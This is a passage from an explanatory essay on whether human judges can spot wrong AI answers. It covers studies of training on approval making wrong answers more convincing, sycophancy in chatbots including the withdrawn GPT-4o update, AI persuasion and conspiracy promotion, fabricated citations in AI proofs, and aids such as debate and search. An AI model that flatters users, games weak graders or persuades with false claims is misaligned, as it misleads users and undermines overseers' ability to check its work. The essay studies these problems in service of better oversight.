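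The critics repaired only the version with the Arena reward model and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more of the repaired model's wrong answers. It still got 28% of questions wrong, and training might have made those wrong answers more convincing as well as rarer. In the programming task, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the effect there.

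Wen and colleagues reply that they intended the reward to be flawed, and that they left out the story to simulate real graders, who often don't have time to check a long document. They also say that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they never told the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They point to earlier experiments on the same reading task in which judges didn't see the full story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these choices. The paper's table of training data lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have worked out what happened.

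A bug in the training doesn't change the finding that people with the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. However, they had only three minutes, and at an ordinary reading speed a person would read about a fifth of a 5,000-token story in that time.

The claim that standard RLHF produces such models now has much less support. In the original experiment, the reward hardly depended on soundness, while in the repaired one it could. Commercial training probably includes both kinds. Priya is in much the same position as a reward model without the story when she rates a biography of an obscure composer without a reference work, but not when she rates a summary of a page she has just read.

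### Flattery in commercial chatbots

Better evidence on standard training comes from models that companies have released. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found that five AI assistants were sycophantic in a range of tasks. For example, the assistants changed correct answers when users questioned them and gave more favourable feedback on arguments that users said they liked. The researchers also analysed the human preferences used to train such models, and found that judges were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. As Wen and colleagues point out, however, the researchers told the model to write deceptive answers for the test of people's judgement, so that test shows less about what ordinary training produces.

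Sycophancy is a more serious problem for judges than long answers or confident wording. A knowledgeable judge can discount style and go by whether an answer fits what she knows. But a sycophantic model adapts the content of its answer to what she has told it she believes, so even a wrong answer may fit. The pharmacist in the earlier example could be 75% sure of an answer that fitted what she knew, because only 40% of the model's wrong answers also fitted. If the model learned from her questions what she expected, and 60% of its wrong answers now fitted, the chance that such an answer was correct would fall to 67%, but she would feel just as sure as before.

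In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their ideas too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It went ahead because the model did well in its standard evaluations and the users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it.

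The users in the small test liked a model that the company soon decided was worse, as one would expect if approval had stopped tracking soundness. But OpenAI did not publish figures for accuracy or false acceptance, and it explained the cause only tentatively. The ratings also came from users rather than paid graders, a difference that Chandna and colleagues consider important. They accept that optimizing for users' feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on graders' feedback. A grader can follow instructions to check facts, and the answer usually isn't about her own life or opinions. A user who asks whether to quit her job has more reason to reward the answer she hoped for.

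### What makes a model persuasive

Companies rarely say how a change in training affected their models' accuracy, but persuasion researchers have measured accuracy alongside persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their opinions. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of them as accurate.

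One part of the study closely resembles training on approval. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open models, this shifted people's opinions by 2.32 percentage points more and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

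The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The March 2025 version, an update to the one from August 2024, was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed between them, so we can't conclude from this that training on approval caused the decline.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations had the most factual claims and, as Rand's explanation of political chatbots would predict, also tended to be less accurate. In the rating formula's terms, the number of claims is a matter of style and is negatively correlated with soundness. The correlation isn't inevitable. When the researchers trained models to imitate persuasive conversations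 instead of selecting replies with a reward model, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later compared newer models with skilled persuaders. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

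Participants also rated how much they felt their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants may have had too little time to evaluate what they read. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, including the time spent writing replies.

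When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also different from getting her to accept a wrong answer, because she can reasonably change her opinion after hearing good arguments.

### Persuading people of something false

Conspiracy theories are a closer comparison with wrong answers because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The researchers checked the theories from the first three experiments and found that 91% were false.

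With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by an average of 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, even though nearly 23% of the model's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with under 5% of its claims against them. If people could sense the difference between sound and unsound arguments, the model should have been more persuasive when it argued against the theories.

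Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, and rose by that much for 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. When the model later explained which of its claims had been false, belief dropped below its starting level.

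In the first two experiments, participants rated the model's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than its arguments against one. In the first experiment, the average strength rating was 4.11 out of 5 for arguments in favor and 3.84 for arguments against. A company that used these ratings as a reward would be training its model to promote conspiracy theories. The participants had chosen theories they half believed, so they may partly have been rewarding the model for agreeing with them, which would be consistent with sycophancy.

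When the model was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its arguments for the theories raised belief much less, by 4.6 points, partly because it wouldn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Its arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Four newer models were tested without this instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them as asked and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

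So the truth had an advantage when the model, rather than the judge, favoured accurate claims. That protection was incomplete, because a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. In each of the first three experiments, the model's arguments for conspiracy theories still raised belief in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

The models in these persuasion experiments were told to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't, so the experiments don't measure how often training on approval makes models misleading. They do show that judges' reactions would do little to prevent it, at least when judges hear only one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, while consultancy, in which a single AI makes its case, raised their confidence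 without improving their accuracy.

### When a computer checks the answer

Companies now also train models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model gets a reward if its solution to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or if its program passes a set of tests, and no human judge is involved. DeepSeek R1 learned to reason largely in this way. A wrong answer earns nothing, however convincing its explanation, so this training does not directly encourage models to make wrong answers more persuasive.

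Wen and colleagues also tried this on 160 of their questions, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the original rewards. Judges of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. The reading model got better at choosing answers but not at explaining them, and its unconvincing explanations led judges to say they were unsure.

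The programming task also shows that an automatic check can be too weak. The original reward there came automatically from two simple tests, and training against it raised false acceptance by 18.3 points. The result depended on how much of the problem the tests covered. Two simple tests let many wrong programs through, as a hurried judge would, while the full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

A thorough check improves the model's base rate, meaning the share of its answers that are right. This may help users even if they become no better at spotting mistakes. When a model is right half the time, 61% of the answers that Ruth accepts are right. Suppose training makes the model right 90% of the time, but its remaining mistakes are subtler and she accepts 80% of them instead of 60%. Then 91% of the answers she accepts are right. She is much better off, although her own judgement adds only about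 1 percentage point to the base rate instead of 11. The judges who saw DeepSeek R1's answers to entrance-exam problems were in roughly this position, and accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

Many of the questions people ask have answers that a program can't easily check, such as whether a summary leaves out the most important point or whether a biography describes a composer's influence fairly. Companies still rely on human approval to train models on such questions, often the same models they train on checkable problems. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable answers, then trained it further with reward models that scored its answers to general questions for helpfulness. A user who has seen the model solve a hard equation may therefore trust its account of a composer, but what judges liked did more to shape that account.

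## Whether expertise, time and checking tools help

An AI company that doubts Priya's ratings could replace her with a specialist, give her an hour for each answer, or show her another model's criticism of it. If a judge's sense of plausibility depends on what they know independently of the AI, each change should help only to the extent that the judge then knows more of the relevant facts.

Expertise matters a great deal when people have to find answers themselves. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing would score 25%. People who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Judging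 an AI's answer could be easier, because the answer is already there to check, or harder, because it comes with reasons for believing it.

### Specialists who judge AI output

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-generated postconditions, which are statements of what must be true once a piece of code has run. A postcondition for a sorting program might state that the sorted list has the same items as the original. The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which implies a false acceptance rate of about 51%. Their AUC, calculated as for Ruth, was about 0.61. Ordinary readers of GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.59 in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

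For one function, 92% of the programmers who assessed the correct postcondition judged it accurately, compared with 10% of those who assessed the incorrect one. This may be because a nearly correct postcondition holds for most inputs, so a programmer who mentally checks a few ordinary ones will find nothing wrong. The programmers were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

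Teaching experts did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), which had them check an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. But they seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one.

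In both experiments, specialists' rejections were more reliable than their acceptances. If half of the outputs were wrong, the programmers would be right about 65% of the time when they rejected a postcondition and about 59% of the time when they accepted one. For the teaching experts, the figures would be 81% and 62%. Magnus's sniff test is similarly better at exposing bad answers than at confirming good ones.

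Specialists can also lack the particular fact they need. In *MedFabric* (2026), three people with biomedical training tried to pick the fabricated answer from each of 120 pairs of answers to medical questions. They also saw a passage of evidence, but it didn't always contain the fact that would have exposed the fabrication. Their majority verdict scored 53.3 on a scale where guessing would get about 50. The three agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.42), so they seem to have shared some misleading impressions. The test was harder than ordinary use because it used fabrications selected to be hard for a language model to detect. Even so, general medical training did little for judges who couldn't look up the detail in question.

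None of these experiments gave the same outputs to lay people, so they can't show how much the specialists' training helped. A 2025 paper in *NEJM AI* by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues comes closer to comparing the two groups. Physicians sorted AI-written medical answers by accuracy, and 300 lay people then rated them alongside doctors' answers without knowing who had written which. On average, the lay people rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The physicians saw a difference that most of the lay readers missed, but the experiment couldn't detect the physicians' mistakes because it used their verdicts as the measure of accuracy.

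### Proofs that experts first thought were right

Mathematics offers a better test of experts, because other experts can eventually determine whether a proof is correct. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers secret for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense", and reported that experts began to question some credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the answers came out.

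OpenAI, which has many mathematicians on its staff, initially thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). After reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it concluded that the proof was wrong. That left five proofs that it thought had a high chance of being correct.

Google's AI agent Aletheia attempted the same problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that three outside specialists in symplectic geometry all judged the agent's proof for Problem 8 correct before the deadline. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team consulted more people, and in the end five out of seven judged it correct. Nobody found an error. The two dissenters thought that an important step needed more detail. Most of the others also found parts of the proof vague, but they didn't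 think this was serious enough to fail it.

One of Aletheia's two attempts at Problem 7 was correct, and the other is a clearer case of a hidden mistake. It relies on the claim that a certain quantity must be even because it is twice another whole number, but this follows only if the object involved is finite in the right way. Another Google model automatically checked the attempt, rated it "fixable" and revised it, but the fatal error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed" and reports that GPT-5.4 also had difficulty refuting it.

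In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on a second set of ten problems and recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees read each proof without knowing which system had produced it. Of the 39 proofs, 17 were flawless or needed only minor revisions.

According to the referees' reports, the AI proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with a remark that the claim followed by "standard arguments". A reader who doesn't know the field may take the detail as a sign of care, but an expert knows which steps are hard, checks them, and notices when the argument is missing.

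In one proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially what the system had been asked to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it. All three referees caught this. In another proof, the system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows for exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to find that error.

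Good writing was a poor guide to correctness. The referees found one proof for Problem 8 generally lucid, but rejected it because the crucial step was missing. They thought one proof for Problem 7 was badly written and far too long, although its mathematics was correct.

Expert referees sometimes disagree. To get reliable verdicts for testing automatic checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) set aside one system's error-filled proofs, then kept only the 16 of the remaining 30 or so on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements may have been about how serious a flaw was rather than whether it existed.

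Expert review is also slow, and wrong proofs take up much of the time. In the third set, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could therefore score below zero, while a blank page scored zero. Under this rule, a system gains by leaving out a proof that is probably wrong, however convincing it looks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best system passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven.

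### Proofs that a computer has checked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

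Within a day of publishing 722 math manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on the same work. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have read all 722 so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

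Experts' first impressions could also lead them to reject correct proofs by this model. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of its texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting badly written proofs is sensible for a mathematician who receives many worthless ones from strangers, because among human authors bad writing often goes with bad mathematics.

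With Lean, judges don't need to rely on their impressions of a proof, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about an earlier set of OpenAI's results. For example, if a mistake in a definition means that no objects satisfy it, every claim about "all such objects" is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Judges therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

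Definitions also seem to be a weak point for AI systems. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied a largely AI-written Lean version of a well-known theorem in geometry. It passed the computer's check with no gaps, but an expert reviewer found serious problems with its definitions and organization. These problems made it less useful to other mathematicians but don't mean the theorem is false. The AI agents were good at fixing faults that the computer could detect but remained poor at choosing definitions.

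### Errors in expert answer keys

Experts who write and review answer keys can accept a wrong answer for the same reasons as other judges. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI, a research organization. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Easier benchmarks have errors as well. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked thousands of questions from MMLU, the exam collection that Steyvers and colleagues used, and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had errors. An average error rate of 6.5% makes little difference when comparing weak models, but when a model gets 95% of the answers right, more of its disagreements with the answer key can come from errors in the key than from its own mistakes. A specialist who thinks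 such a model is right and the key is wrong is therefore worth taking seriously.

### Search results beside the answer

If specialists are too scarce, a company can try to give ordinary judges some of the access to the facts that specialists have. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Each answer was correct or contained either a minor or a major error. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to search for themselves. The gaps in the table are the differences between the ratings of answers with errors and those of correct answers.

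| What participants saw | Correct | Minor error | Major error | Gap, minor | Gap, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Answer and search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 1.53 |

Search results made people better at telling correct answers from those with minor errors, roughly doubling the gap between their ratings. Ratings of correct answers stayed the same when the results appeared automatically and rose when people searched for themselves, so the results didn't merely make people suspicious. The Penn State experiment with a verification button couldn't test whether people got better at telling answers apart, because its chatbot was always wrong.

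Even after searching, people rated answers with minor errors 3.4 on average, which is above the middle of the scale. The questions were also easy to look up, with a correct answer in about 91% of the search results, so searching may help less with harder questions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned low-quality sources. Someone checking a chatbot's answer about an obscure composer may also find few reliable pages.

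People given search results also rated the model itself lower (about 3.3 out of 5) than people without them (3.55). A company that relied on user ratings might therefore remove a feature that helped users catch errors.

### Debate, criticism and explanation

Another way to help a judge is to have two AI systems argue for different answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on the long stories that Wen and colleagues later used. The judge can't read the story, but the debaters can quote from it. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%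 for judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

These gains must come from judges getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a judge who has to choose one of two answers can't improve by doubting both. The 2026 study of debate and consultancy suggests that debate still helps people when the models are newer.

Hearing both sides isn't enough by itself. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short exchanges of arguments did not help people answer hard questions about the same kind of stories. Reading both sides didn't help Palta and colleagues' participants either, but the arguments they read contained no new evidence. Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, could see which quotations really appeared in the story. A quotation the judge can trust gives her some of the facts, and each debater has a reason to find quotations that hurt the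 other side. It is less clear whether debate would help with a question that no short quotation can settle.

A model can also criticize an answer without defending another. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human judges had rated as flawless. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. A judge who believed every critique would reject more wrong programs and more right ones, so she might become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which suggests they could dismiss some of its false alarms.

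More recent systems treat disagreement between models as a warning that an answer may be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to check each claim in an AI's answers against European heart guidelines. In a blind expert review of 100 claims that the checker had accepted, five were wrong, though none was made up. One gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170, an error a cardiologist might miss unless she remembered the exact figure.

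Claims that another model had disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for other claims, so experts could save a good deal of time by starting with the disputed ones. However, the 27% comes from only three errors in 11 claims. If the two groups together represent all the accepted claims, disputed claims were about 4% of the total and contained roughly a third of the errors, so an expert who reviewed only those would miss the other two-thirds.

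Explanations are less reliable aids because they usually come from the same model as the answer. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people decide whether claims were true. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with relevant passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. The explanations were much quicker to read than the passages. But on claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with the passages.

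The explanations raised participants' average accuracy because ChatGPT was right more often than they were. People followed it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy depended on the model's. The benefit of matching an answer's wording to a model's confidence came from the model in much the same way. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this dependence, but people did no better overall than with the passages alone. Palod and colleagues' results with DeepSeek R1 suggest that the problem persists with newer models.

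The aids that most clearly helped judges tell correct answers from incorrect ones were search results, verified quotations and encyclopedia passages, which judges could trust without trusting the answer. After reading one, a judge can rely more on her sense that an answer is right, because that sense now depends partly on facts the model didn't supply.

### More time and rarer errors

Extra time helps when a judge can use it to find the facts. The long stories in these experiments come from QuALITY, a 2022 collection of reading questions. People who read the whole story answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while people with very little time could answer only about half. The tasks differ, but most of the errors that Wen and colleagues' judges made in three minutes would probably disappear if the judges had half an hour to read.

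Time helps much less when judges cannot establish the facts. People who tried GPQA questions outside their fields spent half an hour on each, yet their accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues' programmers made more mistakes judging the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them. If Priya rereads a biography three times without a reference book, it will become more familiar each time, and research on repetition suggests that she may believe it more.

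Better models create another difficulty because their errors are rarer, and people miss a larger share of things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among radiologists, who missed 12% of breast cancers in a test where half of the cases had cancer, but 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

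When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous response in a 2007 experiment, the effect of rarity mostly vanished. Many of the misses were therefore probably hasty key presses rather than failures to see. A judge who types "looks fine" after fifty good answers in a row may be making a similar mistake.

People can miss a larger share of a better model's errors and still miss fewer errors in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss 35 tools if half of the pictures had one, but only three if one in a hundred did. Experiments on AI answers usually include many errors. Half of the answers that Palod and colleagues showed people were wrong, and about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors. If rarity affects readers as it affects people searching pictures, these experiments underestimate how likely people are to accept a wrong answer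 when it comes from a model that is right 98% of the time.

In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving people short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback after each response. A company could similarly start Priya's day with a batch of answers that contains many known errors, and tell her which ones she missed. However, they also found that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target, and has less effect on how well they can tell targets from other objects. After such a batch, Priya would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.
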